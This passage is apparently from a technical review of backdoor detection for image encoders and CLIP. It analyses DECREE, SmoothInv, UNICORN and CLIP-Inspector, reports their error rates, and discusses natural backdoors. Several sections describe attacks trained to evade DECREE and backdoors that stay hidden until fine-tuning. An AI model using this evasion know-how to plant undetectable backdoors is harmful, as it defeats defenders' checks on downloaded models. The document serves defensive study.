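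The AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored encoder has a smaller PL1 than a randomly chosen clean one. It was 0.998 across all encoders and 1.000 for the CLIP encoders alone. The three missed encoders therefore had smaller patches than practically all of the clean CLIP encoders, even though they scored above 0.1. A threshold such as 0.12 might have caught them, and Feng and colleagues say that a slightly higher threshold would work for this kind of attack. However, a threshold of 0.12 would also have flagged the clean ImageNet encoder that scored 0.111.

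How much a flag should worry a defender also depends on how common backdoors are. Suppose that one in a hundred encoders available for download has a backdoor, and that DECREE performs as it did in this test, detecting 99.1% of backdoored encoders and wrongly flagging 1.8% of clean ones. The probability that a flagged encoder really has a backdoor is then

$$\frac{0.01\times 0.991}{0.01\times 0.991+0.99\times 0.018}\approx 0.36$$

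So nearly two thirds of the flags would be false alarms. A flag is still strong evidence, since it raises the probability that someone attacked the model from 1% to 36%, but for most downloads it would only be a reason to look closer, not enough to conclude that there was an attack. The 1.8% is uncertain because it comes from only two encoders.

The test set also favoured DECREE. Feng and colleagues included only encoders with an ASR of at least 99% for attacks with a target picture, and required a high score on a similar measure from Carlini and Terzis for attacks with target captions. The planted trigger was a white square in the lower right corner, except in smaller tests with other colours, textures and positions. The CLIP encoders all came from one public model that Feng and colleagues trained further on ImageNet, so they provide little evidence of how clean CLIP models from different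 sources would vary.

Feng and colleagues had none of OpenAI's training images when they scanned CLIP, yet DECREE separated clean from backdoored CLIP encoders at least as well as it did encoders in any other setting. This weakens a complaint in *BackdoorIDS* (2026), which proposes a different defence and groups DECREE with methods that rely too strongly on training data to be suitable for encoders from outside sources.

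### Patch sizes on CLIP

In 2025, Abdelraheem and colleagues ran DECREE on two other versions of CLIP, the smaller ViT-B/32 and the larger ViT-L/14. They compared the original public model with copies they had backdoored. The table gives PL1 as a percentage, and the ratios show how many times larger the clean model's patch is than the backdoored model's.

| Model | ViT-B/32: PL1 | Ratio | ViT-L/14: PL1 | Ratio |
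|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 14.74% | – | 30.08% | – |
| BadNets | 2.12% | 7.0 | 1.94% | 15.5 |
| Blended | 4.45% | 3.3 | 3.55% | 8.5 |
| WaNet | 9.23% | 1.6 | 4.39% | 6.9 |

Abdelraheem and colleagues describe the backdoored models' patches as an order of magnitude smaller than the clean models' patches. Only BadNets on ViT-L/14 reaches a factor of ten, though Blended on the same model is fairly close. None of the three attacks reaches it on ViT-B/32, where the clean model's patch is only 1.6 times as large as the WaNet model's.

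The results still extend Feng and colleagues' findings to triggers that aren't small patches, since all six backdoored models, including those with Blended and WaNet triggers, scored below 0.1. Feng and colleagues had largely set such triggers aside. When they tried WaNet on a CIFAR-10 encoder, its ASR was 10.23%, about chance for ten classes, and they concluded that such triggers hardly work in self-supervised learning because there is no concrete label to aim for. On CLIP, WaNet had an ASR above 93% in both models. Captions may explain the difference, since they give training the kind of concrete target that an image-only encoder lacks.

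The smaller differences in the table may not be reliable, because each value comes from a single model and Abdelraheem and colleagues don't indicate how much it would change with another run or another copy of the same attack. WaNet on ViT-B/32 is less than one percentage point below the threshold, so a second run might well put it above.

The choice of clean model is also a problem. The backdoored models had been trained further on image-caption pairs, whereas the clean one was CLIP as OpenAI released it. Some of the difference in patch size could therefore come from the further training itself rather than the poisoned pairs. A copy trained on the same pairs without any poison would have been a better comparison, but the published sizes don't include one. Ordinary training seems unlikely to shrink a patch by a factor of 15, but it could plausibly shrink one by a factor of 1.6.

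### A fixed threshold or a reference model

Besides using the 0.1 threshold, Abdelraheem and colleagues compared each suspect with a *reference model*, a model believed clean, of the same architecture and pretraining. This seems useful because clean scores vary between encoders, from 0.111 for the ImageNet encoder to 0.301 for ViT-L/14. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (2025) puts the clean score for EVA, another pretrained image encoder, at around 0.5.

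A score of 0.12 would therefore be normal for the ImageNet encoder, but 2.5 times smaller than the clean patch for ViT-L/14 and about four times smaller for EVA. The fixed threshold of 0.1 would pass all three. To fall below it, a backdoor in EVA has to shrink the patch to a fifth of its clean size, while a 10% reduction is enough in the ImageNet encoder.

Comparing the suspect with a reference model requires a reference that the defender trusts, and if that model does the same job as the suspect, the defender could use it instead. The comparison makes most sense when the suspect has had useful further training that the public original lacks, but that training also affects the patch size, as it may have done in the CLIP results.

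A defender with only one reference model also can't tell how much clean models differ from each other. Among the clean ResNet18 encoders of Feng and colleagues, the one shown as an example scored 0.154 and two others scored below 0.1. Clean encoders with the same architecture and training data differed by a factor of more than 1.5, about as much as clean CLIP and WaNet differ on ViT-B/32. With several reference models, a defender could at least check whether the suspect model's patch is smaller than all of theirs, much as Neural Cleanse compares each label with the spread of the others. But training several models the size of CLIP is expensive.

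### Backdoors that leave a large patch

Feng and colleagues tried DECREE on three further attacks. It detected CorruptEncoder, whose trigger is a patch, with a PL1 of about 0.08, but missed CTRL and SSLBackdoor, which both scored around 0.23. The miss on SSLBackdoor is less serious because that attack had an ASR below 10%, so its trigger seldom worked. Feng and colleagues attribute the miss on CTRL to its trigger covering the whole image. This can't be the full explanation, because DECREE later flagged Blended and WaNet on CLIP, and their triggers also cover the whole image. Whether such a backdoor also responds to a small patch seems to depend on the attack and the model.

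They also trained encoders specifically to evade DECREE. The weight $\alpha$ sets how strongly the training favours evasion over the attack. Each row below is an average over ten ResNet18 encoders.

| $\alpha$ | Clean accuracy | ASR | PL1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.22% | 99.73% | 0.056 |
| 0.5 | 72.95% | 93.60% | 0.084 |
| 1.0 | 72.48% | 69.90% | 0.140 |
| 2.0 | 72.08% | 31.00% | 0.276 |

As PL1 rises from 0.056 to 0.276, the ASR falls from 99.7% to 31.0%. Feng and colleagues conclude that an attacker can hardly escape detection and keep a high ASR. The trade-off is clear in these encoders, but the conclusion is a little too strong. The detection threshold lies between the second and third rows, so an attacker could escape with an ASR of at least 69.9%, and possibly much higher, which is still dangerous. The experiment also tests only one way of escaping detection, on one small architecture,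 and an attacker could try others.

Several later attacks avoided the trade-off. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* provides the strongest evidence. In its experiment, DECREE gave encoders with a new attack, BadVision, scores of 0.220 on CLIP and 0.498 on EVA, both close to the clean encoder's score. It gave every encoder with an older attack, BadEncoder, a score below 0.1, so a faulty setup doesn't explain why it missed BadVision. Comparing against a reference model wouldn't have helped either, because the patches recovered from BadVision encoders were about as large as those from clean encoders.

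*IPBA* (2025), which studies encoders that several parties train together without sharing their data, reports PL1 values above 0.1 for all its backdoors. *DSBA* (2026) reports the same for another attack on self-supervised encoders. A score above 0.1 is weaker evidence that a backdoor fully evades detection than a score close to that of a clean encoder. The three CLIP encoders that DECREE missed in the original test also scored above 0.1, but they would still have stood out in a comparison with clean CLIP encoders.

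The most recent result is also the hardest to interpret. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina et al., 2026) studies a backdoor that stays inactive until someone fine-tunes the encoder on clean data. DECREE flagged none of five encoders before fine-tuning, none of five afterwards, and none of ten clean models.

DECREE may have had nothing to find before fine-tuning. In the ResNet50 encoders trained on ImageNet and intended for satellite and aerial images, the trigger had an ASR of 0.01% at that stage, so the dense area may not have existed yet. After fine-tuning, the ASR was 87.05%, so the miss is stronger evidence of a limitation in DECREE. However, the trigger is a faint change to the whole picture, which Feng and colleagues did not design DECREE to detect.

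However, Jin and colleagues used their own reimplementation of DECREE, and their detection results include no backdoor that DECREE is known to catch. A search that never found a small patch in any model would have produced the same three zeros. Five encoders is also a very small sample. Even if DECREE detected 45% of such backdoors, it would miss all five about one time in twenty.

DECREE detects almost none of these attacks, but that rate may not hold for backdoors in general, because the results come from papers that introduce new attacks, and researchers have little reason to publish an attack that a well-known defence from 2023 still catches. The results do show that an attacker who knows about DECREE can evade it, so a large recovered patch is poor evidence that an encoder is clean.

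Other trigger-inversion methods may do better against the same attacks. Jin and colleagues also adapted CLIP-Inspector, a 2026 detector designed for CLIP models, and it flagged all five of the CLIP models they had attacked. This result isn't directly comparable with DECREE's, because they ran DECREE on ResNet50 encoders. They also report no false-alarm rate for CLIP-Inspector on clean CLIP models.

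## What it means to have recovered a trigger

DECREE's verdict depends only on the size of the recovered patch. But the search also returns the patch itself, and it is tempting to treat that as the attacker's trigger. The claim that a search "recovered the trigger" can mean any of four things:

- The patch is *effective*: stamping it on most images pushes the suspect model to one output, either a label or a small region of embedding space.
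- The patch is *specific*: it doesn't do the same to a clean model of the same kind.
- The patch is *target-matching*: the output it produces is the one the attacker chose.
- The patch is *faithful*: it resembles the planted trigger.

A defender can test whether a patch is effective using only the suspect model. Testing whether it is specific also requires a reference model. Testing for a target match requires the target label, and testing for faithfulness requires the planted trigger. The defender has neither, so in practice only researchers who planted the backdoor can run those two tests.

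### Each claim can hold without the next

A pattern can be effective without being specific. If someone pastes a large photograph of a banana over most of a street scene, CLIP will probably label the result "banana" whether or not it has a backdoor. A search can also produce an effective pattern for a model that nobody attacked. In *CLIP-Inspector*, Jindal, Anand and colleagues (2026) ran Neural Cleanse on a clean CLIP classifier for Caltech101, a set of object photographs. It found a large patch, equivalent to about 20% of the picture, that produced the chosen label on 99.64% of images. They ran a separate search on each model, so the result doesn't show that one patch works on several models, but it does show that an effective patch isn't enough to prove that a model has a backdoor.

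A specific pattern may have nothing to do with the attacker's target. Suppose many photographs in the attacker's fine-tuning data carry a photo agency's logo, and their captions mention the agency. The logo might then strongly affect the fine-tuned model's output but not the original CLIP's. A search that found the logo would return a pattern that is effective and specific but doesn't lead to "banana". A later section examines a real patch that leads to "television" instead of the attacker's label.

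A pattern can also produce the target label without resembling the trigger. In *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers*, Sun and Kolter studied an ImageNet classifier whose planted trigger, a single pixel near the upper left corner, had an ASR of 79.73%. They also ran a plain adversarial search, which makes small changes all over one photograph until the classifier outputs the target label. Such searches tend to produce patterns that look like random noise, but adding the result of this one to other photographs gave an ASR of 84.89%, higher than the real trigger's.

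A recovered patch may also closely resemble the real trigger without activating the backdoor. Jindal and colleagues trained one kind of backdoor to respond to an exact noise pattern and ignore slightly altered copies of it. If that training works as intended, even a nearly perfect copy of the trigger found by a search could have no effect.

### What DECREE's objective guarantees

DECREE's constraint of 0.99 ensures that the patch gathers the embeddings of the images in the search closely around one direction. This guarantees only that the patch is effective on those images, at least in embedding space.

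DECREE's objective doesn't specify the direction in which the patched images' embeddings should point. Rotating all of CLIP's image embeddings together, while leaving the caption embeddings fixed, would not change the cosines between images, so DECREE would return the same patch. But every image would then lie near different captions, and the patch would lead to a different label. Because DECREE can't distinguish these two models, it can't guarantee that the patch it finds leads to the attacker's target.

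The objective also contains no clean model, so it doesn't test what the suspect's patch does to one. Comparing the patch's size with that of a reference model's patch doesn't test this either. The defender would have to stamp the suspect's patch on images and measure their similarity in the reference model. Feng and colleagues did this with a planted white square, which barely raised the similarity in a clean encoder, but they report no such test for the recovered patches.

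Finally, DECREE can only paint a pattern over the picture, and this rules out some triggers entirely. Take two images that both have the value 0.5 at a certain pixel. The pixel to its right has the value 0.2 in one image and 0.9 in the other. A warp that moves everything one pixel to the left replaces the 0.5 with 0.2 in one image and with 0.9 in the other. With a mask value $m$ and a pattern value $\Delta$, DECREE's formula gives

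$$(1-m)\times 0.5+m\Delta$$

in both images. The two results are always equal, so no choice of $m$ and $\Delta$ can reproduce the warp. DECREE did flag both of the WaNet models that Abdelraheem and colleagues built from CLIP, but the patches it recovered can't be copies of the planted trigger.

### Two places where embeddings can gather

Suppose that a backdoored encoder has two regions where a patch can gather the embeddings of all images. The attack created one of them, around the attacker's target. The other is natural, meaning that it already existed after pretraining. Let $\kappa_{\text{planted}}$ and $\kappa_{\text{natural}}$ be the sizes of the smallest patches that reach the two regions. Both patches meet DECREE's constraint, so a perfect search returns the smaller one:

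$$\min\|m\|_1=\min(\kappa_{\text{planted}},\ \kappa_{\text{natural}})$$

The table shows four invented encoders for images of 100 × 100 pixels, with sizes in fully replaced pixels.

| Encoder | Patch size for planted region | Patch size for natural region | Region DECREE finds | PL1 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, clean | – | 3,000 | natural | 0.30 | clean |
| B, backdoored | 300 | 3,000 | planted | 0.03 | backdoored |
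| C, clean | – | 800 | natural | 0.08 | backdoored |
| D, backdoored | 1,200 | 800 | natural | 0.08 | backdoored |

Encoder B is the case that DECREE was designed for. Encoder C causes a false alarm. DECREE gives the right verdict on encoder D, but bases it on a patch unrelated to the attack, which it would have returned even if the attack had never happened. If the defender then trained encoder D to ignore this patch, and the training affected only the natural region, DECREE would return the 1,200-pixel patch on a second scan, with a PL1 of 0.12, and classify the encoder as clean while the backdoor was still there.

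A patch for the planted region can easily be the larger of the two. If the attacker trained the encoder to respond to a warp or to faint noise, the search has to find a painted patch with a similar effect, and that patch may need to be big. DECREE's requirement of 0.99 can also make the patch bigger than the planted trigger (see the previous section).

An imperfect search may also end at the larger patch if that patch is easier to reach from the random starting point. Running the search from several starting points might find both regions. A reference model would also help, because the patch from encoder D would gather the embeddings in a clean copy too.

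### Planted and recovered patches compared

Feng and colleagues give the sizes of both planted and recovered patches, which is enough to put a limit on how faithful the recovered ones can be. Let $M$ be the mask of the planted square and $m$ the recovered mask. One measure of their overlap is the sum of the smaller value at each pixel divided by the sum of the larger:

$$\frac{\sum_{i,j}\min(M_{i,j},m_{i,j})}{\sum_{i,j}\max(M_{i,j},m_{i,j})}\ \le\ \frac{\text{smaller norm}}{\text{larger norm}}$$

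The overlap is 1 for identical masks and 0 for masks that share no pixels. The inequality holds because the numerator can't exceed the smaller norm and the denominator can't be less than the larger norm.

| Encoder | Planted square | Planted norm | Recovered norm | Highest possible overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | white, 10 × 10 | 300 | 114 | 38% |
| CIFAR-10 | green, 10 × 10 | 300 | 250 | 83% |
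| CIFAR-10 | random texture, 10 × 10 | 300 | 50 | 17% |
| ImageNet | white, 24 × 24 | 1,728 | 7,932 | 22% |
| CLIP | white, 24 × 24 | 1,728 | 8,060 | 21% |

The CIFAR-10 rows are averages over five encoders, and the other two rows come from one encoder each. On CLIP, even if the recovered patch covered the whole planted square, nearly four fifths of the patch would lie outside the square. On CIFAR-10, the recovered patch leaves at least 62% of the white square uncovered.

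The recovered norm is also a poor guide to the size of the attacker's trigger, because changing only the colour and texture of the square can change the norm by a factor of five.

The positions of the recovered patches are more encouraging. Feng and colleagues planted their squares in the lower right corner, and the patches recovered from backdoored encoders tend to cluster towards that corner, while those from clean encoders are spread over the whole picture. Only a few examples were compared, and by eye, but they suggest that the search found the planted region in these encoders rather than a natural one.

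Feng and colleagues accept the mismatch because their goal is detection, which they don't think requires recovering the exact trigger the attacker planted. This is a fair answer on faithfulness, since DECREE's rule uses only the patch's size. However, it doesn't address specificity, because detection itself goes wrong when a small patch exists without any attack, as in encoder C. It also doesn't cover other uses of the patch. A defender who wants to block incoming images that contain the trigger needs a fairly faithful copy, and one who wants to warn users about a particular label needs a target match.

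### Reconstructing a trigger from one image

Sun and Kolter aim to recover a pattern that resembles the true trigger. They call a recovered pattern *successful* if it has a high ASR on the backdoored classifier and *faithful* if it is close to the true trigger, for example in appearance. They assume the target label is known when they measure ASR, so a successful pattern in their sense is both effective and target-matching.

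Their method, SmoothInv, starts from a single clean photograph. Ordinary gradients tend to lead to adversarial noise, so SmoothInv first replaces the classifier $F$ with an average over noisy copies of the input:

$$G(x)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}F(x+\delta_i),\qquad \delta_i\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

SmoothInv uses 40 noisy copies by default. In one version, a diffusion model removes the noise before classification. SmoothInv then runs 400 steps of gradient descent to find a change $p$ to the photograph that makes $G$ output the target label, with a limit on the L2 norm of $p$. It uses no mask and no penalty on size.

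The averaging helps because a pattern has to work on many noisy copies at once. Random noise tends to disrupt finely tuned adversarial noise, but many planted triggers still work. Earlier research also found that the gradients of classifiers that resist adversarial noise tend to highlight recognisable features of a class. For a backdoored classifier, the trigger is one of the features of the target class.

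Sun and Kolter tested four backdoored classifiers. The table gives results for the version without a diffusion model. A trigger's size is the average L2 distance between an image with the trigger and the same image without it.

| Planted trigger | Size | ASR of planted trigger | ASR of plain adversarial pattern | ASR of SmoothInv pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polygon on an object | 47.51 | 100.00% | 36.00% | 88.00% |
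| Coloured 30 × 30 square | 25.09 | 54.00% | 54.00% | 88.20% |
| Nine pixels | 3.08 | 99.29% | 84.08% | 99.50% |
| One pixel | 1.04 | 79.73% | 84.89% | 99.53% |

The SmoothInv patterns are successful, and three of them work better than the planted trigger. But the search allowed a change of at most 10, so it could not have fully reproduced the polygon or the coloured square. For the single pixel, the search could make a change almost ten times as large as the attacker's, which may explain why the recovered pattern works so much better.

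The evidence for faithfulness is visual. In the polygon model, SmoothInv produced a concentrated green area on the foreground object, where the attack had placed a green polygon. In the two models with tiny triggers, it produced high-contrast pixels in the upper left corner, where the real triggers were. For the coloured square, it produced scattered spots in some of the square's colours. Sun and Kolter say that the method doesn't recover the tiny triggers exactly.

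SmoothInv can also help identify the target label, because a pattern made for the attacker's label works on other photographs, while patterns made for other labels barely do. SmoothInv still requires a classifier with labels, so it can't replace DECREE on an encoder. An attacker can also exploit the smoothing. When the planted trigger was a 10 × 10 square of random noise, the diffusion model made it completely ineffective, and only the version of SmoothInv without a diffusion model recovered a working pattern.

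### Searching beyond painted pixels

SmoothInv was tested only on patches. For warps and photo filters, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, change what the search can express. (They are a different group from the one behind Neural Cleanse.) They first convert the image into another representation with a function $\phi$, apply a mask and a pattern there, and convert the result back:

$$\tilde{x}=\phi^{-1}\big((1-m)\odot\phi(x)+m\odot t\big)$$

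Here $t$ is the pattern and $\odot$ multiplies element by element. If $\phi$ leaves the image unchanged, the formula is the same as in Neural Cleanse. The defender doesn't know which representation suits the attack, so UNICORN trains two neural networks during the search, one to serve as $\phi$ and the other as its inverse. These networks can combine neighbouring pixels, so the argument that a painted patch can't reproduce a warp doesn't apply to UNICORN.

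On a WaNet classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the pattern Neural Cleanse recovered had an attack success rate of 61.90%, compared with 99.95% for UNICORN's. The difference was much smaller for an ordinary patch trigger, where the rates were 92.40% for Neural Cleanse and 99.61% for UNICORN. UNICORN took 2.7 times as long as Neural Cleanse.

Two neural networks can alter an image in many ways, and this extra freedom makes it harder to find a trigger specific to the planted backdoor. Wang and colleagues warn that the search could return general transformations instead. UNICORN therefore limits the size of the mask, requires the altered image to look similar to the original, and adds a condition on the classifier's internal activations.

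This last condition relies on the observation that in a backdoored classifier, a small group of activations responds to the trigger and determines the label regardless of the others. UNICORN selects about 10% of the activations in one layer and takes their values from an image with the recovered pattern and the rest from a different clean image. The classifier must still output the target label. In a test on eight attacks, adding this condition raised the average ASR of the recovered patterns from about 65% to 94%.

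The condition still doesn't involve a clean model, and a natural backdoor strong enough to override the rest of the picture might meet it too. A detection test provides better evidence. UNICORN flags a classifier if the recovered pattern for any label has an ASR above 90%, and it flagged 1 of 20 clean classifiers and 18 of 20 WaNet classifiers. So patterns that meet all of UNICORN's conditions seem to be uncommon in clean classifiers, at least small ones of this type, though the test doesn't show what a pattern recovered from a backdoored classifier would do to a clean one.

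Wang and colleagues measure faithfulness by comparing the internal activations that the planted and recovered triggers cause, so their scores reflect the triggers' effect on the model rather than their appearance. The cosine similarity was 0.88 for a patch and 0.80 for WaNet, but only 0.69 for an attack that reduces the number of colour levels. They attribute the remaining differences to backdoor attacks being inaccurate, meaning that the model also learns to respond to patterns that merely resemble the trigger. If so, nothing would make even a perfect search favour the attacker's trigger over those patterns.

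UNICORN also recovered triggers from encoders with a BadEncoder backdoor. Their average attack success rate (ASR) was 97.01%, close to the 97.87% of the planted triggers. But the search used a reference picture from each target class and moved the stamped images towards it, so matching the target was part of the objective. A defender with an unknown encoder has no such picture. DECREE works without one, but as a result it can't ensure that its patch leads to the attacker's target.

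### A fixed budget for every label

Jindal and colleagues designed CLIP-Inspector, the most recent of these methods, for a case that DECREE can't handle. In that case, a company hires a provider to adapt CLIP to its own classes. The provider hides a backdoor such as BadCLIP (prompt-learning) in the small network that produces part of each caption, and leaves the image encoder unchanged.

For each candidate label $c$, CLIP-Inspector searches for a faint pattern $\delta$ that covers the whole picture:

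$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le 4/255}\ \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\Big[l_c(x+\delta)-\max_{k\neq c}\,l_k(x+\delta)\Big]$$

Here $l_k(x)$ is the cosine similarity between the image and the caption for label $k$, and the limit prevents any colour value from changing by more than 4 on a scale of 0 to 255. $D$ is a set of 1,000 unlabelled photographs that don't show any of the candidate classes. The search goes through them once, in about 32 steps.

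Neural Cleanse and DECREE compare how large a patch must be to produce a given effect, while CLIP-Inspector fixes the amount of change for every label and compares the effects. A label looks suspicious if its pattern has an unusually high ASR and the search reached a low loss. CLIP-Inspector combines the ASR and the loss into one score and flags the model if the highest score is at least two standard deviations above the average.

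With 50 labels, this threshold would be very lenient on its own, because if the scores were normally distributed, about two thirds of clean models would have at least one label above it. In their test of an adaptive attack, Jindal and colleagues also ignore a score if the recovered pattern has an ASR below 50%, which would remove many of these chance results.

On Caltech101, the recovered pattern for the attacker's label had an ASR of 94.74% in a model backdoored with BadCLIP (prompt-learning) and 7.51% in a clean model. The patches that Neural Cleanse found exceeded 99% in both. A short search apparently can't find a pattern this faint that works in the clean model, so finding one in a suspect model is better evidence of a backdoor than a high ASR alone.

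Jindal and colleagues tested CLIP-Inspector on 50 models, one clean and four backdoored for each of ten datasets. The attacks were BadCLIP (prompt-learning), Blended, WaNet and SIBA, which slightly changes 1,600 pixels. CLIP-Inspector judged 47 models correctly, missing two backdoored models and wrongly flagging one clean one. A method that flagged every model would have got 40 right. Because only ten of the models were clean, CLIP-Inspector's false-alarm rate is still quite uncertain.

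Its AUROC, the same measure as the AUC in the previous section, was 0.973. An adapted version of Neural Cleanse reached 0.495, which is no better than guessing, and an adapted version of the method by Tao, Shen and colleagues reached 0.687. Both methods were designed to find triggers that change few pixels, so they were at a disadvantage against faint patterns that cover the whole picture.

CLIP-Inspector also had an easier task because the labels it scanned, up to 50 per model, always included the attacker's target. Even so, it appears to have missed the attacker's label and flagged another in the model with a WaNet backdoor for EuroSAT, a set of satellite images. The counts for individual labels imply this mistake, but the model isn't among the three errors because the verdict that it had a backdoor was correct.

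### Does a successful repair show that the pattern is close to the trigger?

Jindal and colleagues also used the recovered patterns to repair the small network. They added the pattern for the most suspicious label to clean training images, kept the correct labels, and fine-tuned the network on these images. The ASR of the planted trigger fell below 10% for every attack, while clean accuracy stayed about the same. They conclude that the recovered patterns are functionally close to the attacker's trigger.

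To test this, they repeated the fine-tuning with other training images. The table shows the planted trigger's attack success rate (ASR), averaged over the ten datasets.

| Images used for fine-tuning | BadCLIP (prompt-learning) | Blended | SIBA | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before repair) | 99.0% | 99.7% | 66.3% | 92.7% |
| Clean images only | 85.2% | 87.3% | 8.3% | 82.6% |
| Images with random noise | 73.3% | 40.0% | 8.6% | 86.5% |
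| Images with the pattern for another label | 60.3% | 56.0% | 5.4% | 70.0% |
| Images with the pattern for the suspicious label | 7.6% | 7.6% | 5.8% | 5.3% |

For SIBA, the repair provides no evidence about the pattern, because clean images worked almost as well and the pattern for another label worked slightly better. For the other three attacks, only the pattern for the suspicious label brought the ASR below 10%. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore can't explain the repair, and the pattern must be connected in some way to the backdoor's target.

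That connection could be that the pattern and the trigger activate the same mechanism in the model, as "functionally close" suggests. But fine-tuning may teach the model to resist anything that pushes images towards the suspicious label, whether or not it works like the trigger. The comparison with another label can't rule this out, because that pattern pushes images towards a different label. A better comparison would use a pattern that leads to the attacker's label but is unrelated to the backdoor, such as one found by searching a clean model with a larger budget. If that pattern repaired the model equally well, the repair would show only that the defender had found the right label.

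Most of the recovered patterns can't closely resemble the planted trigger. CLIP-Inspector can change each colour value by at most 4 steps, while the Blended trigger changes some values by 40 or more and SIBA by up to 8. WaNet moves the picture's content, which no fixed added pattern can do. Of the four planted triggers, only the one from BadCLIP (prompt-learning) is within the range that CLIP-Inspector searches.

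Jindal and colleagues also report the structural similarity (SSIM) between images with and without each pattern, where 1 means that the two images are identical. These scores measure how visible a pattern is, not how closely the recovered pattern resembles the planted one. For BadCLIP (prompt-learning), the average was 0.96 for the planted trigger and about 0.94 for the recovered patterns. However, the recovered patterns score about 0.94 for all four attacks, even though the planted triggers range from 0.51 for Blended to more than 0.99 for SIBA.

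On models with the backdoor trained to ignore altered copies of its trigger, the planted trigger had an average ASR of 64%, and the patterns recovered by CLIP-Inspector averaged 70%. On the ImageNet model, the figures were 72% and 99%. The planted and recovered figures come from different test images, so the comparison is only approximate. Still, if the recovered pattern were a near copy of the trigger, the attacker's training should have made it weaker than the original. The search more likely found a different pattern that leads to the same label. Fine-tuning on these patterns still reduced the planted trigger's ASR to 4%, so fine-tuning on a pattern may remove a backdoor even if the pattern isn't a close copy of the trigger (see the section on unlearning).

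## Backdoor-like patterns in models nobody attacked

A *natural backdoor* is a small pattern that reliably pushes an unattacked model to one output. Encoder C in the previous section was an invented example of a false alarm caused by a natural backdoor, but researchers have found such patterns in real models, including CLIP.

### What else can produce a working patch

A *universal adversarial perturbation* is a single pattern, found by optimisation, that makes a model misclassify most images. Tao, Cheng and colleagues distinguish it from a natural backdoor in *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*. The perturbation changes each pixel by at most a small amount, whereas a natural backdoor can also be a patch or a photo filter. A natural backdoor also leads to one particular label, while the perturbation only has to produce wrong labels.

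The second difference doesn't always hold, because a search for a universal perturbation can also aim at a chosen label, as CLIP-Inspector does when it searches for a faint pattern for each label. A pattern found this way in a clean model fits both definitions. The form of the pattern still matters for defence. Tao and colleagues tested a method that guarantees correct predictions under faint universal perturbations. Its guarantee covered 66% of images on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 41% on CIFAR-10, but 0% on both datasets when the images carried a natural patch trigger.

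A model may also default to one label whenever a picture is hard to read. Any patch that hides enough of the picture would then make that label more likely. To check for this, a defender can stamp random patches of the same size and shape on the images. If those lead to the label about as often as the recovered patch does, the recovered patch's colours don't matter.

| Explanation | Where it comes from | How small the pattern is | Does a clean copy share it? |
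|---|---|---|---|
| Planted backdoor | an attacker's data or training | the attacker chooses; 0.5% of the picture for a BadNets square | usually not |
| Natural backdoor | ordinary data and training | 0.9% of the picture in one classifier | often, if it learned from the same data |
| Universal adversarial perturbation | features that the model relies on too heavily | covers the picture, but faintly | possibly, if both models use those features |
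| Preference for a label | for example, uneven training data | no particular pattern | probably, after the same pretraining |

### Natural backdoors in downloaded classifiers

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) give an early example in *EX-RAY*. They stamped a 25 × 25 patch in the corner of hummingbird photographs, and a clean ImageNet classifier labelled 78% of them "junco", a small songbird. The patch looked a little like a junco's eyes and beak.

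In November 2022, Tao, Wang and colleagues published a larger study, *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*. They reported 315 natural backdoors in 56 models downloaded from the internet, while scanners built for planted backdoors found at most 65. The version presented at the security conference ACSAC in 2024 uses the term "inherent" backdoors and reports the same total in 54 models, 40 for images and 14 for text, with at least one in every model.

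The search works backwards from known attacks. For each type of planted trigger, Tao and colleagues look for a change $g$ of the same type that has a similar effect on a clean classifier $f$:

$$\min_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_x\big[\ell(f(g(x)),\,t)\big]+\lambda k\left[\frac{d\big(h(g(x)),\,h(x)\big)}{\delta}\right]^{b},\qquad b>1$$

The first term favours changes that produce the target label $t$. In the second, $d$ measures how much the image has changed, $h$ selects what to measure (pixels, or features such as colour and texture), and $\lambda$ and $k$ are weights. The limit $\delta$ comes from the planted attack of the same type, and the penalty rises steeply as the change approaches $\delta$. Like CLIP-Inspector, the search limits the size of the change and tests how well a change within that limit works. Most searches on ImageNet models used 300 images, and most on CIFAR-10 models used 100.

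The clearest result is for VGG16, a standard ImageNet classifier from the official PyTorch website. A patch with the area of about 22 × 22 pixels, 0.9% of the picture, made the model give the same label to 93.82% of the 50,000 validation images. The patch is only about twice the area of the BadNets square planted in CLIP. A general preference for a label can't plausibly explain this, because hiding 1% of a photograph seldom makes it hard to recognise.

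Patches also worked on all 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers, with ASRs of 76% to 96%. WaNet-style warps averaged only 31.5%, and Tao and colleagues conclude that natural backdoors of this type don't occur. A warp that sends nearly every image to one label would therefore be better evidence of an attack than a patch with the same effect.

The comparison between 315 and 65 is less impressive than it looks. The older scanners found only patches or similar changes to a limited number of pixels, which is what they search for, whereas the total of 315 covers four classes of change. One attack replaces half of the picture with part of another image, and its natural version succeeded 99.95% of the time on average. A high success rate is expected from such a large change, which also stretches the study's own requirement that a person should still see the original subject. The ASRs for CIFAR-10 are also the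 highest the search achieved over several target labels, so an attacker who needs one particular label might do worse.

How often natural backdoors are found in clean models also depends on the search. Tao and colleagues found a patch with an ASR above 90% in 11 of the 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers, while UNICORN, using the same cut-off, flagged only one of 20 clean classifiers. UNICORN's limits on the mask, or its condition on the classifier's activations, may have ruled out patches that Tao and colleagues would have counted.

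### Training data as a cause

If a natural backdoor comes from the training data, other models trained on that data should share it. Tao and colleagues searched for patterns that worked on three CIFAR-10 classifiers at once, then tried them on five others with different architectures. Most of the patterns also had an attack success rate above 70% on those five. The rate for one pattern, which changed the style of the whole image, dropped to around half on some models.

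In another test, they trained three classifiers, each on a random 80% of the training images. A patch found on one had an ASR between 80.9% and 96.3% on the other two. The patches for all three models consisted mostly of blue pixels, so the classifiers had apparently learned the same unreliable cue. But the three training sets overlap heavily, so the test doesn't show how well a patch would transfer between models trained on unrelated data.

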